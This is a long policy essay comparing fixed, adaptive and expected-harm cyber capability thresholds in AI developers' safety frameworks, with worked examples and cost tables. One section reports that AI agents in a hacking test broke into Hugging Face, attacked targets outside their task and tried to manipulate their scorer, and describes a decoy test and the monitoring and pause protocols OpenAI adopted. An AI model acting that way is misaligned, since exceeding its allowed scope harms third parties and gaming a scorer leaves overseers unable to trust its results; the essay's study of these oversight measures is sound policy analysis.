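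OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provided the confirmation on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. In expert-led assessments, it built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when the browser opened a prepared file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

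OpenAI published its definition of Critical long before this evidence appeared, so anyone can compare the two. The zero-days and working exploits fit the definition. It's less clear that the targets count as "many", since the systems OpenAI describes are a browser, the browser's JavaScript engine and an operating system. OpenAI could have argued that three closely related targets aren't many, but it chose the stricter reading. The published definition gave outsiders something definite to check, which is part of what supporters of fixed thresholds want. However, OpenAI still had to interpret it, and a company under more financial pressure could have read the same words the other way.

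OpenAI then released the model with its more dangerous functions held back. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work, with more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version trained to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded against the model itself, and OpenAI relies on separate detection systems to catch those.

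OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release in the same post. Under the framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders can read the evidence afterwards but have no vote in the decision.

### An incident below the line

In July 2026, a month before the Astra announcement, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to manipulate the system scoring them. The incident did little tangible damage.

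This still posed a problem for the thresholds because the agents had acted without being asked, and most of the discussion until then had been about people who misuse a model. OpenAI now names malicious users and a model's own unauthorised actions as two routes to severe harm, and notes that the second applies inside the company as well as after release.

The model involved in the Hugging Face breach had not reached Critical, so the framework didn't require the special safeguards during development that might have stopped the breach. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model to reach that level, had no part in the incident. The company's main monitoring wasn't running on the model involved either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what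 the model could do. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it already used for released products and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in, so the threshold for using them inside the company was too high.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI posted on 18 August 2026, requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, so some safeguards that the framework reserved for Critical models now start one level lower. The monitoring inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the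 cost of running the monitored models.

Lowering the threshold would not address every risk, because a model's capability doesn't determine how it behaves. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This was one company's test of one kind of misconduct, and OpenAI had already drawn on the incident when it prepared Astra. Even so, a threshold based only on hacking ability would have ranked Astra as the more dangerous model, which is the wrong order for this risk.

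Because the two events overlapped, it is also harder to attribute the pauses that followed to the threshold. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In one post it gives both the incident and Astra as reasons, and in a later one it links the two-week pause to the incident. The stricter rules for Astra itself can be attributed more clearly to the threshold. For example, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools on 7 August, the day of the first announcement.

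### Whether a company can bind itself

OpenAI also said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework. Constantin calls this a rewrite and reports that most of the document dates from December 2023. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no finished text, but one may exist, since companies sometimes publish these documents quietly. Google DeepMind, for example, released version 3.1 of its framework without a press release, which it had not done before.

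OpenAI's practice has so far become stricter, although rewriting its rules within weeks of reaching the top threshold looks like what those rules are supposed to prevent. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and training with no live internet access. OpenAI also had a clear reason to revise the text. It went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months, and the framework has no level above Critical to set a stronger successor apart. OpenAI therefore had to rely on judgement beyond the cyber levels when it held back one such successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

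Anthropic is the best argument against the claim that companies need fixed thresholds to show restraint. It had no cyber threshold when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. In November it delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. OpenAI, which did have a threshold, also restricted its best hacking models. But Anthropic could have put Mythos Preview on general sale without breaking its policy, while OpenAI would have had to explain why its published rule no longer applied.

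Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and proposes legislation. La Nación reports that his plan would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. This is a strong endorsement of thresholds, although Anthropic, which he heads, had removed its unfinished cyber category nine months earlier. His reasoning is consistent enough, since a threshold that binds only Anthropic would lose it business, while a law would bind its rivals too.

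OpenAI has reached a similar position. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. The proposal concerns AI in general, and its first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Its limits would be agreed in advance but could change as safeguards improve, so they would not necessarily be fixed.

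### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure it, which would make companies' thresholds comparable before any such law exists. Any company could set a stricter threshold for itself. Auditors could compare companies right away, and penalties could follow if governments create a body with the power to impose them. For cyber, they propose graduated minimum thresholds, so that a model reaches a low one well before the higher ones.

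The lowest threshold depends on how often a model completes its task in tests. A raw success rate can mislead when there are few attempts, so the paper uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of true success rates compatible with the results. A model crosses the threshold when the lower end of that interval is above zero.

At this level, the rule requires only that the model succeed at least once, so the confidence interval adds nothing. If a model succeeds once in *n* attempts, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*), or about 0.25% for ten attempts and 0.025% for a hundred. The lower end shrinks with more attempts but is exactly zero only when the model never succeeds.

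One success is a reasonable trigger for an early alarm. A single real success proves that the model has the ability, and an attacker who can retry many times may need only one. Failures are weaker evidence, since even ten in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. A model with a true success rate of 1% has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but about a 95% chance in 300. A developer that tests less is therefore less likely to trigger the alarm, and it also saves money.

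The shared procedure would have to fix the number of attempts or reverse the burden of proof. A rule could do the latter by treating a model as over the threshold until tests bring the upper end of the confidence interval for its success rate below a set limit. For a limit of 1%, that would take 368 attempts without a success, which is practical for a short task but much less so for a long simulated attack on a company network.

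If the rule depends on one success, a model that lacks the capability can also cross the threshold by fooling the scorer once. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to manipulate their scoring system. Someone therefore has to inspect the successful run. This is easy when there is only one, so false successes are a smaller problem than too few attempts.

The strongest models probably passed the lowest threshold some time ago. Claude Mythos Preview had already completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks from start to finish. The lowest threshold can still catch a new developer's first capable model, but regulators would need the higher ones to tell today's leading models apart. The companies' own wording gives regulators little basis for setting those higher thresholds, since Anterola and colleagues conclude that a common threshold as high as OpenAI's Critical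 is not achievable for now.

### Defensive tools on the wrong side of the line

A fixed threshold applies no matter who is using the model, and because attackers and defenders need the same skills, the best tools for defenders will be among the first to cross it. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have to weigh the benefits to defenders, though only some frameworks mention the effect on defenders.

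Supporters can answer that a threshold triggers safeguards, and that the choice of safeguards determines how much defenders lose. Astra crossed OpenAI's highest threshold, and some defenders could still use its full capabilities within weeks. The tests also helped defenders a little, because OpenAI began reporting the two zero-days in V8 to its maintainers. A threshold that exempts defensive tools would be hard to write. An exploit that proves a flaw to a maintainer also works for an attacker, so the exemption would have to depend on who the user is, which a capability test can't measure.

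The answer is reasonable but incomplete, because safeguards can still disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately intends, including for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops. A volunteer who runs an automated scan of an open-source project overnight could therefore have no results in the morning.

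That volunteer's loss makes sense as long as the restrictions keep attackers from abilities they can't easily get elsewhere. If a free model with the same abilities appears next year, attackers will use that one, but a fixed threshold will keep Astra restricted, which will mostly hinder people who follow the rules.

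## The case for adaptive capability thresholds

An adaptive capability threshold moves by a stated rule as defences, patching speed or the abilities of other available models change. Under such a threshold, OpenAI could loosen Astra's restrictions once a free model with the same abilities appeared. Supporters reason that the same skill can be very dangerous one year and nearly harmless the next. A model that breaks into unpatched file servers is a serious problem if half the world's file servers lack the patch, but much less of one once their owners install it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, argues more generally that risk depends on more than the model itself.

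Researchers noticed early on that fixed thresholds have trouble accounting for defensive uses. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) discusses how a developer could use a safety case to argue that its model is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument with evidence for each step, and industries such as nuclear power already use them. The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it doesn't reach any dangerous capability threshold. Buhl and colleagues think developers can already make reasonable inability arguments, but they list as an open question how to "account for defensive uses of capabilities".

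Mozilla's repairs to Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview illustrate the difficulty. An attacker who got the model afterwards would have faced a harder target, but the repairs would not have changed the model's score on a capability test unless the test used Firefox itself. An adaptive threshold has to change to reflect such repairs. Developers and researchers have tried measuring a model against the speed of defenders, measuring it against other models, and revising risk estimates as evidence arrives.

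### Faster than defenders can patch

Meta's Frontier AI Framework contains a threshold that depends on defenders' speed. In the Frontier Model Forum's compilation, it covers automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". A model that finds and exploits such flaws in a week would cross the threshold if defenders needed a month, but not if they needed a day.

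*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also quotes the scenario that Meta attached to the threshold. In it, the model finds flaws that would take expert human teams a month or more on average, and does so quickly or for much less than attackers would pay on the black market. Meta then proposes testing whether the model can reliably find and exploit flaws in complex real-world code. That is an ordinary fixed capability, so a tester who checked only for it would never learn whether defenders had become faster. The month isn't clearly defined either, since expert teams now use AI themselves. It is also unclear whether a flaw counts as patched when the maker publishes the patch or only when owners install it.

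Adaptive thresholds give developers an incentive to let defenders use new models first. If defenders have a model for three months before anyone else, they may find and fix many of the flaws that attackers would have found with it. The model could then fall below the threshold even though it has not changed. Early access would not have this effect under a fixed threshold.

A rule about n-days is easier to calculate than Meta's rule about zero-days. The time an attacker has to use an exploit is the time owners take to install the patch minus the time the model needs to turn the patch into a working exploit, or zero if the model is too slow. For example, if the model needs one day, assumed installation times of 43 days and 12 hours would give the attacker 42 days and zero days respectively.

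| Time the model needs | Attacker's time with a 43-day window | Attacker's time with a 12-hour window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 days | None | None |
| 1 day | 42 days | None |
| 8 hours | 42 days and 16 hours | 4 hours |

A rule could set the threshold at the point where a model gives attackers any time to use an exploit before defenders patch. A model that needs one day to build an exploit would be far over that threshold if patching takes 43 days, but under it if patching takes 12 hours. Faster patching would therefore let everyone use more capable models.

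Calif's researchers needed about eight hours for their FreeBSD exploit. If an attacker had started when the patch came out and worked at that speed, even owners who patched within 12 hours would have been exposed for a while.

Averages are also misleading here. Suppose 95% of servers install the patch within 12 hours and the rest take 43 days. The typical window is 12 hours, so the one-day model stays under the threshold. But out of 100,000 servers, 5,000 remain open to it for 42 days, and AI agents make it easy to look for them. Meserole (2026) warned a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government are particularly exposed for this reason. A workable rule would have to state which systems count and how many of them can be patched late. It would also need a separate part for zero-days, because they have no patch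 yet.

### No worse than what is already available

A developer can instead compare its model with what attackers already have, as Amazon does in its threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows a similar comparison for safeguards but keeps the capability levels fixed. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

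According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 was looser because it let the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. The paper lowered the policy's score for this.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies marginal risk to a whole release. The company aimed to ensure that releasing Beam, an open-weight model, would add no risk beyond what already existed. It rates a model's cyber risk as Limited if the model causes no material shift in the offence-defence balance and no material growth in threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". A Critical rating requires the model to contribute decisively to a severe attack on critical infrastructure or to a broad weakening of defences. The same harm must also have been impossible with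 an open model already released or a frontier model without robust safeguards.

Reflection AI rated Beam by running it on 50 hacking challenges from the security company Irregular. Beam worked alone, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge, and had to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It ranked second among the models tested on the 14 hard challenges, but failed the single expert one. The two best models each solved 31 of the 50. Reflection AI judged Beam in line with comparable open models and rated it Limited.

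The results suggest that Beam is no better than the leading open models, the comparison the rating depends on. They are weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with Beam. Reflection AI ran the tests with its own general-purpose software, which it hadn't tuned for hacking, and it expects that better software would raise the score. Anyone who downloads the weights can write that software. The test setup may also have lowered Beam's score, because Beam failed easy challenges when most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them.

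Reflection AI also counted the benefit to defenders of an open release, an issue Buhl and colleagues left unresolved. But the company, which wanted to release the model, judged that benefit itself and didn't put a figure on it or explain how much risk it could offset.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But it says that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model's abilities with those already available, and that a comparison at release can't settle how much harm the model will eventually do, since people can retrain it. The framework therefore recommends explicit triggers for new evaluations. These triggers help most when a company runs the model on its own servers and can tighten access if the results are bad. A developer can't recall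 open weights that people have already downloaded, so for Beam the threshold can tighten only for the next model.

### An estimate that changes with the evidence

Jackson and colleagues object that most developers treat a threshold as a yes-or-no cut-off, without probabilities. They propose calculating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading to it. When new evidence about one variable arrives, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

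Their example is phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The first step is to break the threshold into variables that researchers can estimate, such as how well the AI writes and how good the email filters are. The final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Researchers then set starting probabilities using past data, tests and expert opinion. They can give more weight to estimates from more confident experts, as if those estimates came from larger samples.

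The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes phishing emails at expert level, and strong filters protect 50% of employees. The experts also estimate how often an employee will open the email in each case:

| Email | Weak filter | Strong filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert level | 50% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 12% | 2% |

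Weighting the four cases by their probabilities gives a 13% chance that the employee opens the email. The developer has promised to add safeguards if this figure exceeds 20%, so the model is under the threshold.

Then the model passes a writing test that 90% of expert-level models and 20% of other models pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this model is expert level rises from 30% to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66%. This change raises the network's final variable to 20.5%. The model has now crossed the threshold, so the developer must add safeguards.

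A year later, a survey shows that strong filters now protect 80% of employees. The final figure drops to about 11%, which puts the model back under the threshold. Even if the developer were certain that the model wrote at expert level, the figure would be only 14%.

In this example, the 20% limit stayed fixed while the amount of capability it allowed changed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) likewise suggests using limits on risk to help set capability thresholds. Analysts can also use the network to answer the question about defensive uses directly, because better filters enter the calculation as a number. They can also work backwards from a bad outcome to its most likely causes, or find which single input would change the result most.

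Real values exist for some of the inputs. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, AI-written phishing messages. The rate was about the same for messages written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, a language model detected 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. But the experiment didn't measure how many employees have a filter that good, and the example depends heavily on that number.

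Jackson and colleagues have built only small "toy" networks so far. They concede that there is no standard way to turn a test result into a probability, and that data on AI-enabled attacks is often missing. Security companies' reports can fill some gaps, but those companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Someone has to update the network, including its structure, because attackers may adopt a method that none of its variables covers. The calculation also can't determine whether the limit should be 20% or 2%.

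### Time to adapt

Better filters and faster patching both take time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the available time an adaptation buffer. It begins when a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced models and ends when the ability spreads to models that almost anyone can use. During that period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

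The buffer ends because a given level of ability takes less computing power to reach after someone first achieves it. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could track large stocks at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to keep a fixed level of hacking ability from ever spreading would be intrusive and futile.

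Toner does support temporary limits, which lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start earlier. She suggests using the time to train operators of critical infrastructure, build new defensive tools with the best models and plan for recovery from major attacks, though she says she is no expert in cybersecurity. She doesn't propose a rule for moving thresholds, but her argument implies that a restriction should come with a review date and a plan for what defenders will do before then.

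How long the buffer lasts is uncertain. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, points to distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. The student gains abilities without the original's safeguards, and attackers can use it freely if its developer releases it openly. He is more encouraging about forecasting. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best models would score 87% on a software engineering test a year later. The leading models scored around 80%. That is a decent forecast of general coding ability, but defenders need to know when a particular kind of attack will become possible, which is harder to predict.

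Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Different kinds of adaptive threshold would then lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a free model can turn patches into exploits within a day, while most system owners still take weeks to install the patches. A new commercial model with the same skill adds little to what attackers already have, so a marginal-risk clause would let its developer release it without special restrictions. A rule based on patching speed would keep it restricted because defenders are still too slow.

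The marginal-risk answer is probably better for that one release, because attackers already have the free model and defenders could use the new one. But the world is still more dangerous than it was before the free model appeared, and the marginal-risk clause gives nobody a reason to address that.

### Whether the threshold only moves up

Critics of adaptive thresholds expect them to rise every year. Each new model becomes part of what is "already available", so the next one can be slightly more dangerous and still add little risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk grows unnoticed because the baseline keeps shifting. Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, see some value in comparing a new model with existing ones, but call it a "slippery slope" to make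 an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the previous one.

One criterion in a threshold published by the AI developer Magic, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, is that a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least ten times. Suppose a developer applied this criterion by comparing each model with the one before, and each model halved the cost. No model would reach the threshold, but after four models attacks would cost a sixteenth of what they did at the start.

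Measuring from a fixed baseline prevents this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the risk from an attack, such as ransomware against a small company, assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI. It then estimates how much risk is added when all the attackers use AI fully. The baseline stays the same no matter how many models other companies release. By that measure, the fourth model in the example would clearly be over the threshold. The drawback is that a harmless copy of that model would be over it too. A developer could reasonably track total risk against the fixed baseline and use marginal risk to decide on a single release, but it would need a rule for cases where the two disagree.

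Thresholds sometimes move down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended some safeguards from Critical models to High ones, lowering the level at which they apply. But it took a break-in to prompt that change, whereas commercial pressure to raise thresholds is constant. A rule fixed in advance could correct for this by making thresholds slower to rise than to fall. For example, the threshold might fall as soon as patching slows or someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, but rise only after six months of measured improvement. Buhl and colleagues similarly recommend updating safety cases at regular intervals and whenever a trigger occurs, such as the discovery of a new way to trick the model.

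Such a rule needs numbers, and developers' policies contain few. According to Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

Numbers don't help much if the developer picks them. In the phishing example, the model exceeded the 20% limit by half a percentage point after the writing test. If the developer had assumed that strong filters protected 55% of employees instead of 50%, the result would have been about 19%, and the developer could have released the model without further safeguards. Either estimate might be defensible, so the developer wouldn't need to lie, and outsiders would struggle to object. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every developer below 25% on defining acceptable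 risk in terms that others can verify.

The usual reply is to appoint an outside judge. Buhl and colleagues note that where safety cases are part of regulation, the regulator typically sets the safety objective, and that if a developer sets it instead, reviewers should assess that choice. A nuclear operator, for example, needs the regulator's approval before it gets a licence. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a weak case might pass because reviewers have to use their own judgement, and that reviewers may come to depend on the industry for information.

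Even in a smaller role, an outside body could remove much of the problem by publishing the figures for patching speed and filter quality that developers must use. Inflation-linked pensions work this way, because the fund uses an inflation figure it doesn't calculate itself.

If a threshold depends on what other models can do, the least careful developer can raise it for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than such a rival limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Even if every company made that promise, they could all lower their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than the least careful developer's.

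Supporters of adaptive thresholds can answer by adding a fixed capability level above which any model would need safeguards, no matter what rivals had released or how well defenders were patching. A sensible level might be the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human help. Below that level, the threshold could still adapt, which could benefit most defensive tools. Above it, the objection to fixed thresholds applies again as soon as a free model has the same abilities. Supporters have to accept that drawback for the most dangerous models or leave the threshold with no upper limit.

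## The case for limiting expected harm

Some researchers want to set all thresholds as in the phishing example, by working back from a fixed limit on risk. Society would first decide how much harm from AI it will tolerate, and analysts would then work out how capable a model can be before the harm exceeds that limit. When defences improve, the capability threshold rises without anyone having to renegotiate the limit.

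Other dangerous industries already set explicit limits on risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) cite a US aviation rule that the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. US nuclear regulators use their limits less directly, to help decide which new requirements to impose on power plants.

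Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend the indirect method for AI. A company or, preferably, a regulator sets a limit on risk. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level helps set the capability threshold, which the developer tests for. The risk limit should inform the threshold but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are much less reliable than tests of what a model can do.

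Setting a limit on expected harm has two advantages over choosing capability thresholds by judgement alone. A company that measures every risk in the same unit can see whether it is accepting far more danger from one ability than from another. A limit set in advance is also harder to explain away later, as is a fixed capability threshold.

### Attempts, success and damage

Anterola and colleagues, who also proposed the graduated minimum thresholds, give a formula for cyberattacks. They divide attacks into types, or pathways, such as phishing and ransomware. For each pathway:

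expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all pathways. Analysts then multiply the sum by a factor for how the model is released, which is 1 for a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access and more than 1 for open weights.

Here is an invented example with one pathway to harm. Without AI, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, for a total of $200 million. With a new model, they make 15,000 attempts and 3% succeed, for a total of $450 million, so the model adds $250 million in harm a year. If limiting access to vetted users cuts attackers' exposure to the model to a tenth, the added harm falls to $25 million. A society that tolerated $100 million in added harm a year would let the developer release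 the model to vetted users but not to the public.

The chance that an attack with several steps succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier ones worked. Anterola and colleagues list seven uncertain steps for taking over a company's network, from getting in to making money, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success. The chance that all seven succeed is only 8.4%. A model that raised the least likely step from 50% to 75% would raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds by half, even if it helped with no other step.

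### What cybercrime already costs

Both the formula and the tolerance need a baseline. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) ask whether a developer should act when AI increases cybercrime by 10%, by 100%, or by some other amount. Nobody can answer that sensibly without knowing how much cybercrime there already is.

GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The report reviews 27 earlier estimates and combines three sources: a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and figures for global spending on cybersecurity. It scales both surveys up from two rich countries to the whole world, which is a large extrapolation and probably accounts for some of the tenfold range. According to the report, publications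 in its series receive extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

In 2024, the FBI received 859,532 complaints reporting losses of $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. Many victims never complain to anyone, so Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound.

The $500 billion covers direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damage to reputations. Including defence spending makes sense for measuring what crime costs society, but it is awkward in a rule about AI. Under this definition, a company that spends an extra $10 million on using a model to find its own flaws adds $10 million to the harm.

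### What a model like Mythos Preview would add

Anterola and colleagues split the $500 billion among ten pathways and estimated how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each if anyone could use it. Grouped by type of attacker, their figures are:

| Attacks | Baseline per year | Added by public access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
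| Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Zero-day chains and supply-chain attacks | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole nations | $30 billion | Under $0.1 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The estimate for ransomware against large firms is based on 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million in harm per success. If the model adds 10% more attempts and 60% of the new ones succeed, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The 60% comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten runs.

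The release condition changes the total enormously:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted users varies because vetting stops some attackers better than others. An amateur rarely passes an identity check, but a government's hackers can set up a convincing company.

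To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. That figure rises to about 7% if the true baseline is $100 billion and falls to about 0.7% if it is $1 trillion.

The $500 billion total and the six runs out of ten come from outside sources, but Anterola and colleagues guessed almost everything else in these tables, including the split among pathways, the number of attempts, the chances of success without AI, the damage per success, the increase in attempts and all the release multipliers. They say so, and warn against using the values for release decisions without independent checks. They chose the rows to add up to $500 billion, so the large share from phishing and other low-skill attacks is an assumption. Whether vetted access passes the $1 billion test also depends on their assumptions. It would fail if a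 little over three times as much harm got past the vetting as they assumed.

The paper's two estimates of one input also differ. The step-by-step calculation put the chance of a successful network takeover at 8.4%, and the simulated attack put it at 60%. Using 8.4% for attacks on large firms would cut that row's figure from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The paper does not resolve the difference.

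A larger problem is that the calculation counts only new attempts. In the invented example, new attempts account for $150 million of the added harm. The other $100 million comes from the original 10,000 attempts, which now succeed 3% of the time instead of 2%. The general formula includes both parts, but the $67.9 billion includes only the first. If existing criminals also used the model and reached the success rates in the paper, they would add another $96.5 billion, bringing the total to about $164 billion. The $67.9 billion can't be an upper bound if existing criminals use the model too, though the paper calls it one because the calculation leaves out the work of defenders.

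Even with a baseline of $100 billion, public access adds $13.6 billion, so Anterola and colleagues are confident that the added harm exceeds $1 billion. They are probably right, but that doesn't help much in deciding which models to release. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime. A $1 billion limit would therefore have kept much weaker models than Mythos Preview off the market. The paper's own lowest threshold, a first complete run of the simulated attack, does not depend on the dollar figures.

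### One year or one incident

The $1 billion figure comes from state law. As Anterola and colleagues describe them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, meaning those that contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law requires the damage to come from a single incident. The formula gives a yearly total, which doesn't match the legal threshold, so the authors use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

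The difference is large enough to reverse the result. In the model, public access adds about 1.9 million successful phishing attacks a year at $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion, but no single attack comes near the legal figure. Only two pathways average more than $1 billion per attack: attacks on critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and attacks on a whole nation, at $10 billion. On the paper's inputs, public access would add one success on either pathway about every 380 years. It would also add one successful supply-chain attack about every three years, at an average of $500 million, and some of those could exceed $1 billion. The annual total is therefore 68 times the reference point, but public access might add a billion-dollar incident only rarely.

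Regulators in other fields set more than one limit. Koessler and colleagues report that limits on deaths usually set a separate permitted likelihood for each level of severity, so a disaster that kills a thousand people must be much rarer than one that kills ten. A cyber rule could likewise set one limit on total annual harm and another on the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident.

The second limit needs a different kind of model, because a single huge loss usually requires something that spreads or something that many people depend on. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models self-spreading worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. It estimates whether attackers could build one, whether they would want to, and how much damage it would do. The main bottleneck is an "elite exploit", which works on widely used software without any action by the user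 and gives the attacker high privileges. An analyst can watch for the ability to create such an exploit far more easily than for a general increase in crime. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid as one that cuts power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about ten thousand times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid, so past incidents are little help in estimating its likelihood.

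### Asking experts for the missing numbers

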